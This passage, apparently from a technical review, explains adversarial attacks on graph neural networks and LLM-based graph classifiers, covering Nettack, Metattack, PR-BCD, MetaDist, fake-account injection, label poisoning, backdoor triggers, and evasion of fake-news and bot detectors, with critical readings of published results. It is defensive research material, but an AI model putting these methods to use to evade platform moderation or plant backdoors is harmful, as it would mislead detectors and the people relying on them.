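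The attack reduced accuracy least on the two graphs of social-media users, partly because each has only two classes (business or personal accounts on Instagram, more or less active users on Reddit). With two classes, a model with no useful information can still guess correctly half the time. The texts may also contain little information about these classes, as the modest accuracy before the attack suggests. None of the ten datasets that Lei and colleagues used contains learners or exercises.

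Ordinary GCNs and GATs withstood the rewritten texts better than SFT-neighbor and many GNNs designed to be robust. A GCN mixes a node's own text with its neighbours', so unaltered neighbours can outweigh one false text. Several of the robust GNNs ignore neighbours that look unlike the node, which helps against false links. But if the node's own text is false, its unaltered neighbours look different from it, and the model may discard the evidence it needs. Lei and colleagues conclude that existing models can resist attacks on text or on links, but seldom both.

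A language model's vulnerability to text and link attacks depends on how it receives the graph. LLaGA, another system in the comparison, gives its language model numerical summaries of a node's surroundings. It behaved more like a GCN, holding up better when the texts changed and worse when the links did. When SFT-neighbor's prompt used random neighbours instead of the best-connected ones, its accuracy on Cora rose from 75.7% to 78.6% under the text attack but fell from 82.4% to 79.1% under the link attack.

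Poisoning the text widened the gap between the two kinds of model. When Lei and colleagues rewrote 80% of the training nodes' texts, SFT-neighbor lost 25% of its accuracy on CiteSeer, while most GNNs lost 5% to 10%. GNNs could still learn from the unaltered texts of neighbouring nodes.

Olatunji and colleagues, among others, had already tested such systems. Lei and colleagues object that these comparisons included language models that did poorly even before an attack, which makes it hard to tell robustness from ordinary weakness. In their own tests, replacing Mistral-7B with three other language models did not remove the vulnerability. Accuracy on WikiCS after the text attack was between 49% and 52% for all four. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. A more capable model might more often detect that a node's text does not fit its surroundings.

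## How do attacks on links, new accounts and training data work?

An attacker who changes links also tries to raise the model's error within a budget, but the budget is a number of changes instead of a distance. Cora-ML, a version of the Cora citation graph, has 2,810 papers and therefore 3.9 million pairs of papers. An attacker who may add or remove five links can choose them in about $8 \times 10^{30}$ ways, far too many to test.

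Gradients are less reliable for links than for attributes, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and a link can only switch between 0 and 1. When Zügner and colleagues compared the gradients for individual links with the change in loss from flipping them, the two often differed, and sometimes the gradient had the wrong sign. Their attack, Nettack, therefore calculates the effect of flipping each link. Later attacks use gradients to decide which links to try.

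### Nettack

Nettack is designed to change the prediction for one chosen node, the target. The attacker controls a set of nodes, and every change to the graph must involve at least one of them. In a *direct attack*, the attacker controls the target itself. In an *influencer attack*, they control only other nodes, such as some of the target's neighbours.

The attacker first trains a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. The two weight matrices then merge into one, $W$, and the class scores for all nodes are $\hat A^2 X W$. For a target $v$ whose current class is $c_0$, Nettack tries to maximise

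$$\mathcal{L}(A, X) = \max_{c \ne c_0} \big[\hat A^2 X W\big]_{v,c} - \big[\hat A^2 X W\big]_{v,c_0}.$$

This is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the current class, so the surrogate's prediction changes once the difference is above zero. When only links change, $XW$ stays fixed, and Nettack only needs to update one row of $\hat A^2$ for each candidate link. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry without recomputing the matrix.

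Nettack uses a *greedy* search, in which it scores every permitted change, makes the best one and repeats the process on the altered graph. When the target is a paper in Cora-ML with four links and the budget is six changes, a direct attack on links needs about 17,000 scores. Testing every combination would take roughly $7 \times 10^{17}$.

In the four-account example from the first section, Ana is linked to Ben and Cem, and Cem is linked to Dia. Suppose the surrogate's $XW$ gives each account a spam score equal to its share of advertisements minus 0.5, which is −0.5 for Ana and Ben, 0.4 for Cem and 0.5 for Dia. An account counts as spam if its score is above zero after two rounds of aggregation. Dia's score is then 0.276, and she wants to get it below zero by changing her own links.

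| Change to Dia's links | Score if made first | Score if made after linking to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Link to Ben | 0.033 | (already made) |
| Link to Ana | 0.092 | −0.024 |
| End the link with Cem | 0.500 | −0.030 |

The greedy choice is to link Dia to Ben. He has fewer links than Ana, so the GCN gives him more weight, and Ana's link to Cem worsens her score. Linking to Ben is not quite enough, so Nettack scores the options again. Removing Dia's link to Cem would have been the worst first move, because it would have left her with no neighbours to dilute her advertisements. Now that she is linked to Ben, it is the best move. Nettack therefore has to recalculate the scores after every change.

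The example also shows that a gradient can overestimate a link's effect. Based on the gradient for the link to Ben, Dia's score should fall by 0.58, which would have been enough. Adding the whole link lowers it by only 0.24, because strengthening the link also raises both accounts' degrees, which reduces the link's weight.

Nettack rejects changes that would make the graph look unusual. One check fits a power law to the node degrees before and after the attack and compares the two fits with a likelihood-ratio test. Zügner and colleagues set the threshold so strictly that the test would reject 95% of pairs of graphs drawn from the same distribution. The other check, on attributes, lets Nettack add a word to a paper only if that word already occurs elsewhere with enough of the paper's other words. Nettack added "david" to papers on neural networks without this check, but chose words such as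 "probabilistic" and "bayesian" with it.

In the original experiments, the attacker could make two more changes per target than the target had links. A GCN retrained on the altered graph classified 1% of the targets in Cora-ML correctly, compared with 90% before the attack. Accuracy was 61% when the attacker added random links to papers in other classes, and 67% for influencer attacks through five of the target's neighbours.

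The results of Gosch and colleagues suggest that, with a budget this large, some of Nettack's successes may have been reasonable changes of prediction. The gap between 1% and 61% still shows that the choice of links matters a great deal.

Nettack assumes that the attacker can see the whole graph, all the attributes and some of the labels, but not the model. Zügner and colleagues also tested attackers who saw only the part of Cora nearest the target. A direct attack still did substantial damage with 10% of the graph, while an influencer attack needed about 75%. On a network with public follower lists, a user could collect the part of the graph around their own account and choose whom to follow. They would not have the moderators' labels or the platform's attributes, so their surrogate would match the platform's model less closely than any surrogate in these experiments matched its target.

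### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, describe Metattack, their poisoning attack on the whole graph, as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{A'} \; L\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A', X)\big)$$

The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the defender finds the best weights $\theta^*$ for the graph they have. The attacker chooses that graph, knowing that the defender will train on it.

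To solve this, Metattack treats training as a long calculation that starts from the graph and ends with a loss. Each training step moves the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A),$$

so the weights after $T$ steps depend on the graph at every step. The *meta-gradient* follows that dependence back to the start:

$$\frac{dL}{dA} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

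Here $\partial L/\partial A$ is a link's effect on the predictions of a trained model, and the product is its effect through the weights that the model learns. From these effects, Metattack estimates for each pair of nodes whether adding the missing link, or removing the existing one, would raise the final loss. It makes the most promising change, retrains its surrogate from scratch and repeats. Changing 5% of the links in Cora-ML takes 399 rounds, each with 100 training steps.

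The attacker doesn't know the correct classes of the unlabelled nodes. In the stronger version of Metattack, the surrogate model predicts these classes from the clean graph, and the attack then maximises the error against those predictions.

Zügner and Günnemann tested the attack on two citation graphs, Cora-ML and CiteSeer, and on PolBlogs, a graph of links between American political blogs. Changing 5% of links raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, from 28.5% to 34.6% on CiteSeer and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs. On CiteSeer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignores links. Changing 1% of links raised the error rate on the two citation graphs by less than one percentage point.

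Poisoning did nearly all of its damage through the weights the model learned in training. In a test with 25% of Cora-ML's links changed, a model trained on the clean graph was still 83% accurate on the poisoned one, compared with 85% on the clean one. A model trained on the poisoned graph was only about 50% accurate, even on clean data. A platform that retrained on poisoned data would therefore have to train again after deleting the false links.

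About 81% of the changes added links, most of them between papers in different classes. This pattern explains only part of the damage, because a baseline that randomly adds links between classes and removes them within classes did much less harm, even though it had access to every correct label.

Metattack assumes more access than any ordinary user has. The attacker doesn't need to know the model but sees every attribute, every link and the training labels, and can connect any two nodes. When the attacker saw only 30% of the papers in Cora-ML and changed 10% of the links, the GCN's error rate rose to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when the attacker saw everything. The attacker with the limited view could still link papers they did not control.

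### PR-BCD and larger graphs

Metattack stores a number for every pair of nodes, which limited it to graphs of about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. For a graph of 2.4 million products, the table of all pairs would take up 24 terabytes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack called projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which avoids the table by using a small random selection of pairs at a time.

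PR-BCD gives each selected pair of nodes a probability of being flipped, which, unlike a link, can change gradually. A gradient step raises the probabilities of flips that would increase the loss. The projection then lowers the probabilities if the expected number of flips exceeds the budget. PR-BCD keeps the promising pairs, replaces the rest with new random ones and repeats. After a set number of rounds, it stops bringing in new pairs and refines the probabilities of the current ones. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), which adapts the method to poisoning, explains that it finally draws several complete sets of flips at random and keeps the most damaging set.

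One run in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) attacked a graph of 169,000 scientific papers, which has about 14 billion pairs of papers. Each round used a block of a million pairs, or 0.007% of the total, so 200 rounds could have covered at most 1.4%. The attack can still work because many different sets of links are harmful, and an attacker doesn't need the best one.

The shortcut did not weaken the attack on a small graph. With 10% of Cora-ML's links changed, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while an attack that considered all pairs lowered it to 66.2%. On the graph of 2.4 million products, changing roughly 2% of the links brought accuracy below 60%, about the level of a model that ignores links, but this meant changing more than a million links. Attacks on single nodes needed far fewer changes. In a graph of 111 million papers, attacks on PPRGo,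 a GNN built for very large graphs, succeeded about 90% of the time when the number of changed links was a quarter of the number the target had.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues also found a flaw in most earlier attacks on whole graphs, which maximised the average cross-entropy. This is the usual training loss, and it keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. On a large graph, an attack could therefore use its allowed changes on nodes that the model already got wrong, raising the loss without lowering accuracy. The researchers replaced cross-entropy with losses that concentrate on nodes near the decision boundary, which could double the strength of an attack.

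PR-BCD assumes full knowledge of the model, the graph and the labels. Only the platform has this information, so the method is mainly useful for a platform that wants to test its own model against worst-case attacks.

### MetaDist

Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, return to poisoning with an attack called MetaDist. It keeps Metattack's cycle of retraining and flipping one link at a time but changes what the attacker maximises. A "teacher" model, first trained on the clean graph, gives each unlabelled node a probability $p_c$ for every class $c$. A "student" trains on the altered graph and gives probabilities $q_c$. MetaDist looks for the link that most increases the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

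$$D = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The next table shows why the choice of loss matters. It gives how strongly one node influences the attack, measured as the total size of the loss's gradient with respect to the node's class scores. The example has two classes, and the teacher is 99% sure of the right one. The middle column is for GraD, a 2023 attack that minimises the student's probability for the predicted class.

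| Student's probability for the right class | Cross-entropy | GraD | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Cross-entropy gives the largest gradients to nodes that are already misclassified, the flaw that Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues had described. The other two losses favour undecided nodes. Peng and Xu attribute part of MetaDist's advantage over GraD to its larger gradients, but size alone cannot be the reason, because multiplying every gradient by ten does not change which link has the largest one. The different shape of the curve is a more plausible explanation.

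MetaDist also uses the student's gradient to update the teacher by one small step per flip, which keeps the teacher's predictions current as the graph changes. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, after each attack changed 5% of the links.

| Graph | Model | No attack | Metattack | Best other attack | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 82.8 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| Cora | GAT | 84.4 | 80.6 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
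| CiteSeer | GCN | 72.1 | 68.3 | 60.5 | 57.6 |
| CiteSeer | GAT | 73.3 | 73.1 | 67.9 | 66.6 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 95.2 | 77.6 | 74.0 | 68.1 |
| PolBlogs | GAT | 95.4 | 88.2 | 82.5 | 75.6 |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 85.6 | 80.6 | 75.4 | 73.8 |
| Cora-ML | GAT | 85.6 | 82.3 | 76.9 | 76.8 |

MetaDist has the lowest figure in every row, although the difference in the last row is far smaller than the variation between runs. All the attacks that need a surrogate model used a GCN, which helps explain why the GAT lost less. On Cora, the GCN lost 15.5 points under MetaDist and the GAT lost 5.8.

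When Peng and Xu replaced the reverse divergence in the loss with the ordinary one, the GCN's accuracy on Cora under attack rose from 67.2% to 75.0%. Removing the updates to the teacher raised it only to 68.4%, though these updates mattered more on the other three graphs. The reverse divergence therefore seems to account for most of the attack's effect.

The comparison includes two versions of projected gradient descent, but both use losses that Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues had already found to be weak for this purpose. One version left the GCN on Cora slightly more accurate than before the attack. The comparison doesn't include a version with the improved losses, so it isn't clear that MetaDist is the strongest poisoning attack available.

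The attacker in Peng and Xu's work typically knows the model's architecture and its training data, and can add or remove any link. They call this setting grey-box and particularly realistic, but it fits an insider, or someone who can edit a dataset before the platform downloads it, much better than a user. They also use the same kind of small research graphs that Zügner and Günnemann used in 2019.

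### Adding new accounts

In a node injection attack, the attacker leaves everything in the graph as it is and adds nodes of their own. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, write the new graph as

$$X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ B^\top & O \end{bmatrix},$$

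where $B$ holds the links between old and new nodes and $O$ the links among the new ones. The original $A$ and $X$ are still there, unchanged. The budget limits the number of new nodes and the number of links each may have, and every attribute must stay between the lowest and highest values found in the graph.

NIPA, an early attack of this kind, poisoned training data. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), it used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to choose the links and labels of its fake nodes one at a time. Later attacks needed fewer nodes. *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on G-NIA, an attack in which a single new node with a single link changed the predictions for more than 90% of targets.

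Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that injecting new nodes can do at least as much harm as changing links between existing nodes, for an undefended GCN without ReLUs. Where an attacker who changes links would connect $u$ to $v$, the injecting attacker places a new node between them and chooses its attributes to have the same effect on $u$. The injecting attacker can then adjust those attributes to do more harm. The proof counts one new node as equal to one changed link, even though the node adds two links and a full set of attributes. Under a stricter count, the advantage might disappear.

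The freedom to choose attributes also makes injected nodes conspicuous. Optimisation can push their attributes to extreme values, like the −10 in the averaging example, which may not resemble those of any genuine account. Chen, Yang and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, each gradient step either makes the new node less similar to its target or leaves the similarity unchanged. A defender can then cut the links between very dissimilar nodes. In their experiments, injection did little or no damage against this simple defence, while changes to existing links still worked on some nodes.

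Tao and colleagues tested five standard methods for detecting anomalies on a graph of products. On average, these found 98% of the nodes that G-NIA had injected. Removing the detected nodes reduced the share of targets that the model misclassified from about 99% to 20%, and the model may have misclassified some of the remaining targets even without the attack.

Attackers can accept a weaker attack to make it harder to detect. Chen, Yang and colleagues add a term to the attacker's objective that rewards similarity between each new node and its neighbours. With this term, injection again defeated the defences that cut links between dissimilar nodes. On Tao and colleagues' graph, however, the five detectors still caught 91% of the injected nodes. Tao and colleagues' own method, CANA, trains a second network to tell injected nodes from real ones using everything within two links of each node,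 and trains the attack to evade that network. They report that this avoids most detection.

Attackers can disguise themselves even more simply by using real profiles. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) describes attacks that could connect a graph only to real users from other graphs. The similarity between neighbours never fell below the range found in the training data, so a filter based on similarity would have removed nothing. An attacker who copies or takes over genuine accounts would have the same advantage.

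Injection is the attack on links closest to what a platform user can do, because it needs no permission to change existing links, as *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) notes. But the limits on attributes in these experiments are looser than those on real accounts, which have to build up many of their attributes over time. A rule that each value must lie within the observed range would allow an account created yesterday to have ten thousand posts and no followers.

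The attacker also needs some feedback from the model, and recent attacks described as black-box differ in how much they expect:

- *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) does without a surrogate but queries the model repeatedly. It starts from a copy of the victim's own attributes and changes them only within a fixed range.
- In *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), the attacker knows the true classes of a small share of the test nodes and trains a surrogate on those.
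- *PEANUT* (2026) needs neither a surrogate nor a long search, but the attacker must be able to read the embeddings of nodes.

A user might learn the true classes of a few accounts by watching which ones a platform removes. Platforms rarely reveal embeddings, and a user who sent thousands of queries would probably hit the limits on automated activity that Apruzzese and colleagues describe at Facebook.

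*GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) describes an injection attack on GNNs whose node attributes come from a language model. The attacker chooses the links and text of the new nodes together, which is closer to what someone creating a fake account has to do than setting numerical attributes directly.

### False labels and planted triggers

In *label poisoning*, the attacker falsifies some of the training labels but doesn't change the graph. The attacker solves a two-level optimization problem, as in Metattack, but the budget limits how many labels can be falsified.

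False labels in the training data can make a classifier reject genuine accounts. Suppose a simple classifier learns from 20 genuine accounts that each score +1 and 20 fake ones that each score −1, and places its boundary halfway between the two averages, at 0. If an attacker gets five of the genuine accounts labelled as fake, the average of the "fake" group rises from −1 to −0.6 and the boundary moves to 0.2. The classifier now rejects every genuine account that scores between 0 and 0.2, even though the attacker didn't alter those accounts. In a GNN, a labelled node's representation also contains its neighbours' data, so one false label leads the model to associate the whole neighbourhood's data with the wrong class.

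Users can do this easily where their own ratings or answers serve as training labels, but less easily through abuse reports.

A *backdoor* is a form of poisoning that leaves ordinary predictions alone. The attacker chooses a pattern, called a trigger, and a class $t$ that they want the model to predict whenever the trigger is present. On a graph, the trigger might be an unusual attribute value or a small group of nodes linked in a particular way. After training, the attacker wants two things to hold for a node $v$ with true class $y_v$:

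$$f_{\theta^*}(G)_v = y_v \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_{\theta^*}(G \oplus \text{trigger at } v)_v = t$$

To plant the backdoor, the attacker attaches the trigger to some training nodes labeled $t$. If the trigger pattern is otherwise rare, the data contains no counterexamples, and the model learns to give the pattern a large weight. Some attacks change the labels of those nodes to $t$. Others, called clean-label attacks, attach the trigger only to nodes that really belong to class $t$, so a moderator who checked the labels would find no mistakes.

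Metattack lowers a model's accuracy, which a platform could notice. A backdoored model, however, can pass every test on ordinary data because that data doesn't contain the trigger. Because graph neural networks aggregate information from neighbouring nodes, an attacker can also place the trigger in an account's neighbours, which would not be possible with most other classifiers. The account that benefits may then show nothing unusual in its own profile.

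A backdoor attack is harder for an outsider to carry out than an evasion attack. The planted examples must remain on the platform until it retrains, enter the labelled part of the data and receive the label the attacker needs. The attacker must later reproduce the trigger pattern around an account of their choice. Each step is possible for someone who runs many accounts over a long period, but they cannot check whether the trigger works until they use it. The risk is greater for a platform that trains on a public dataset or downloads a trained model, because whoever prepared the dataset or model could have planted the trigger and tested it in advance.

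## How vulnerable are fake-news detectors, bot detectors and recommenders?

In published experiments, attackers have changed many of the predictions of GNN-based fake-news and bot detectors by adding links from accounts they controlled. A simple attack on a graph-based recommender had almost no effect until the number of fake profiles was very large. Researchers ran these experiments on public datasets, mostly collected from Twitter (now X), and not on live platforms. Some of the reported success rates are too high because they include mistakes the detector was already making before the attack.

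### Changing a verdict by sharing articles

False and true stories tend to attract different people, so a detector can learn something about an article from the accounts that share it. In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors that use a graph whose edges link users to the articles they have shared. They built two such graphs from Twitter data. One covers 581 articles assessed by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with 276,277 users and 1.07 million shares. The other covers 10,333 articles from GossipCop, which checked entertainment news, with 565,660 users and 3.08 million shares. Each article has 300 numerical attributes computed from its text, and each user has 300 computed from their past tweets.

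The simulated attacker can only make the accounts they control share more articles. They cannot edit articles, and they cannot delete shares because the platform may keep a record of deletions. This is a grey-box evasion attack, in which the attacker knows the detector's architecture but not its weights, and sees the whole graph, including attributes and labels.

The attacker has three types of account, which Wang, Dou and colleagues picked from the existing users by how much news they had shared.

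| Type | Earlier shares | Accounts (PolitiFact) | Accounts (GossipCop) | New shares per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cyborg (partly automated) | More than 10 | 50 | 500 | 3 |
| Crowd worker (paid person) | More than 20, all genuine news | 20 | 100 | 5 |

If every account uses its full allowance, the attack adds 350 shares to the PolitiFact graph (about 0.03% of its existing edges) and 3,000 to the GossipCop graph (about 0.1%).

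A program for each account type learns by trial and error what to share. It receives a reward of +1 when a surrogate detector misclassifies a target article and −1 otherwise. In a *direct* attack, a controlled account shares the target. In an *indirect* attack, an account that has already shared the target shares something else, which changes the account's representation and therefore the target's. Suppose a detector uses plain averages and scores genuine articles +1 and fake ones −1. A bot that has shared only the fake target has an average of −1, and sharing one genuine article raises it to 0. An account that has shared 20 genuine articles hardly changes if it shares another, but it can help the target more by sharing the target directly.

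The table shows the proportion of fake target articles that each detector misclassified after the attack. The first row gives each detector's error rate on all articles before any attack.

| | PolitiFact: GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | GossipCop: GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error, no attack | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random links, controlled accounts | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
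| Random links, new accounts | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Best single account type | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| All three types | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The GCN was by far the easiest detector to mislead on fake articles. On PolitiFact, cyborgs alone were almost as effective against it as all three types combined, and bots alone reached 0.82. Combining the types made more difference against the GAT and GraphSAGE. The attack was less consistent at making genuine articles look fake. Against the GCN, it reached 0.89 on GossipCop but only 0.31 on PolitiFact, slightly below both random baselines.

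Wang, Dou and colleagues describe the attack in their main experiment as indirect, but it is unclear which links it added. An indirect attack needs accounts that have already shared the target, and the study's crowd workers had shared only genuine news, so none could have shared a fake target. The formula for the possible actions also pairs controlled accounts with the targets themselves. The random baselines link accounts directly to the targets, so the comparison may mix two kinds of attack. This could matter because, in a separate test on fake articles with fewer than ten shares, direct sharing worked better against the GAT but worse against the GCN and GraphSAGE.

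### How much of the error did the attack cause?

Wang, Dou and colleagues define success as the share of targets that the detector misclassifies after the attack. If $e_0$ is the share it misclassified before, $g$ the share that the attack turned from right to wrong, and $r$ the share that it accidentally corrected, then

$$\text{success} = e_0 + g - r.$$

An attack that does nothing therefore has a success rate of $e_0$, not zero. On PolitiFact, random links have a success rate of 0.14 against the GAT, which equals the GAT's overall error rate without an attack, so the links may have had no effect. Subtracting each model's overall error rate from the full attack's success rate leaves 0.79 for the GCN, 0.19 for the GAT and 0.08 for GraphSAGE.

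These are rough estimates because the study does not report how often the detectors misclassified the fake targets before the attack. The estimate for GraphSAGE is probably too low. Its error rate after random links was 0.13, below its overall rate of 0.20, which suggests that before the attack it was already more accurate on these targets than it was overall.

The study's percentage gains over random links are hard to compare because their denominators differ. For the GAT on PolitiFact, the reported gain of 57.6% is the difference between 0.33 and the random-link result of 0.14, divided by 0.33. On GossipCop, the reported gain of 250% is the difference between 0.21 and the random-link result of 0.06, divided by 0.06. Dividing by the random-link result on PolitiFact too would make that gain 136%.

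The GAT's 0.33 on PolitiFact may also cover only the easiest targets. Wang, Dou and colleagues report a success rate of 0.33 for articles on which the detector was unsure (a score between 0.5 and 0.7) and 0.18 for the others, so the average over both groups must be below 0.33.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors*, did report the error rates before the attack. They tested the method of Wang, Dou and colleagues on their own versions of the two datasets. On fake PolitiFact articles, the attack raised the GCN's error rate from 0.20 to 0.97, the GAT's from 0.21 to 0.43 and GraphSAGE's from 0.27 to 0.56. The attack clearly works, although this was not an exact replication, because they used a different budget and trained the detectors on only 20% of the articles.

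When Zhu and colleagues tested random links, the GCN's error rate on PolitiFact fell from 0.20 to 0.16. This contradicts an earlier result, in which random links seemed to raise the error rate to almost one half.

### Articles with few shares

Wang, Dou and colleagues also grouped fake articles by number of shares. They used only crowd workers, 10 for PolitiFact and 50 for GossipCop. The table shows the proportion of articles misclassified after the attack.

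| Shares before the attack | PolitiFact: GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | GossipCop: GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 100 or more | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The averaging argument predicts this pattern, but part of the decline may exist because the detectors already classified widely shared articles better before the attack. The study gives no separate error rates for these groups before the attack. Still, the last row shows that the detectors misclassified no more than 6% of the widely shared articles after the attack, so a small group of accounts did little damage there.

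A false story does the least harm if the platform catches it early, but the graph is easiest to manipulate at that stage because the story has few shares.

### When the attacker does not know the graph

Some fake-news detectors use a graph of users and articles, but others use different graphs. DECOR links articles that have many sharers in common. UPFD builds a tree for each article that shows who shared it from whom. BiGCN, a rumour detector, processes such a tree in both directions. An attack computed for one of these graphs may not apply to another.

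Zhu and colleagues therefore add false records to the data that all the detectors use to build their graphs. Their attack, GAFSI, uses surrogate models to choose which controlled accounts take part, which post in the sharing tree each one shares, and which existing text each one copies. The table shows the proportion of fake articles misclassified before an attack, after the method of Wang, Dou and colleagues, and after GAFSI.

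| Detector | PolitiFact: before | Earlier method | GAFSI | GossipCop: before | Earlier method | GAFSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.20 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| GAT | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| DECOR | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| UPFD with GCN | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
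| UPFD with GAT | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| BiGCN | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

Keeping the form of the graph secret did not protect these detectors, and no architecture was reliably safe. GraphSAGE looked fairly robust on PolitiFact in the first study, but GAFSI made it misclassify 92% of fake GossipCop articles, compared with 57% for the GCN.

GAFSI had a large budget, however. It added one new share for every user who had already shared the article, each from a different account, so an attacker would need 1,000 accounts for an article with 1,000 sharers. The attack succeeded less often when Zhu and colleagues reduced the budget. Gosch and colleagues' warning about budgets as large as a node's degree matters less here than for a citation graph, because who shares an article does not change whether it is true.

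The attacker does not see the detector or its graph, but trains surrogates on the same labelled articles as the detector, and so knows more than the term "black-box" implies.

The comparison with the earlier method is also partly unfair. That method produces links but no text, so Zhu and colleagues gave its new posts empty text and attached them to random places in the sharing tree, even though BiGCN uses the text of every post. In a separate test on PolitiFact, GAFSI's success against BiGCN was 0.14 with empty posts, 0.20 with randomly copied text and 0.91 with chosen text. Against UPFD with a GCN, its success was 0.37 with random placement, 0.79 when the posts shared the original article and 0.84 with optimised placement. Much of GAFSI's advantage over the earlier method therefore comes from choosing the text and not placing posts at random.

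### Hiding a bot behind one new account

Bot detectors classify the accounts themselves. In *My Brother Helps Me*, Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2023) tried to hide a bot by adding one new account with one "follow" link, to either the bot or one of its neighbours. The goal was for the detector to classify both the bot and the new account as human. The attacker does not know the detector but can collect the public network and train a surrogate.

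They tested four GNN detectors on two sets of Twitter accounts. Cresci-2015 has 1,950 humans and 3,351 bots. TwiBot-22 has a million accounts, from which they took five groups of about 50,000. After the attack, the detectors classified 95% to 96% of the target bots in Cresci-2015 as human, and 74% to 94% of those in TwiBot-22.

These percentages have the same problem as the fake-news results, because Wang, Qiao and colleagues do not say how many bots the detectors missed before the attack. Only about 9% of the accounts in the TwiBot-22 groups are bots, so a detector could miss many bots and still have high overall accuracy.

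Simpler attacks worked about as well as the full attack against the two most resistant detectors on TwiBot-22. The full attack had success rates of 73.7% and 74.9%. When the new account simply copied the target bot's representation, the rates were 74.9% and 74.1%, and attaching the new account at a random point near the target gave 74.4% and 75.5%. Either almost any new account is enough to fool these detectors, or they were already missing about three quarters of the bots, and the study does not establish which. Against the GCN, the optimised account did better than a copy, with a success rate of 94.0% compared with 86.0%.

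Optimisation was more useful for hiding the new account. On TwiBot-22, the detectors flagged 27% to 39% of the copied accounts but only 3% to 13% of the optimised ones on average. The rates varied widely between runs. For one detector, the mean over five runs was 7.39% and the standard deviation was 14.78%, exactly twice the mean. Five percentages can have that ratio only if four of them are zero, so this detector flagged 37% of the new accounts in one run and none in the others.

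Unlike many injection attacks, this one converts the computed representation back into account data, with limits on each value. The new account has no followers or text and is at most 100 days old. On TwiBot-22, it can have up to 40,000 posts. An account at both limits would have averaged 400 posts a day, which a simple activity check would catch even if the GNN did not.

### Coordinated bots

*ROBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulates a group of 200 bots that cooperate to make a detector misclassify other accounts. The attacker sees all posts, profiles and links, and some of the labels, but does not know the detector. The attacker can add links only from accounts under its control. As in the fake-news study, programs learn by trial and error which links to add, using a GCN as a surrogate for the detector.

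The bots are 100 simple automated accounts, 50 cyborgs and 50 imitations of real users. A diffusion model makes each imitation by adding noise to a real user's attributes and then removing it, which gives a similar but not identical profile.

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the attack for three of the six detectors. The second column gives the baseline accuracy from assigning every account to the larger class.

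| Dataset | Larger class | Links added | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 55.7 (bots) | About 9,100 | 79.1 → 71.9 | 85.5 → 54.1 | 85.4 → 84.0 |
| MGTAB-Large | 73.1 (humans) | About 9,300 | 83.3 → 70.8 | 83.4 → 72.2 | 86.5 → 84.6 |
| Cresci-15 | 63.2 (bots) | About 2,100 | 91.8 → 63.2 | 92.0 → 48.2 | 95.1 → 56.6 |
| MGTAB | 73.1 (humans) | About 6,000 | 78.5 → 76.1 | 73.0 → 72.2 | 85.7 → 83.4 |

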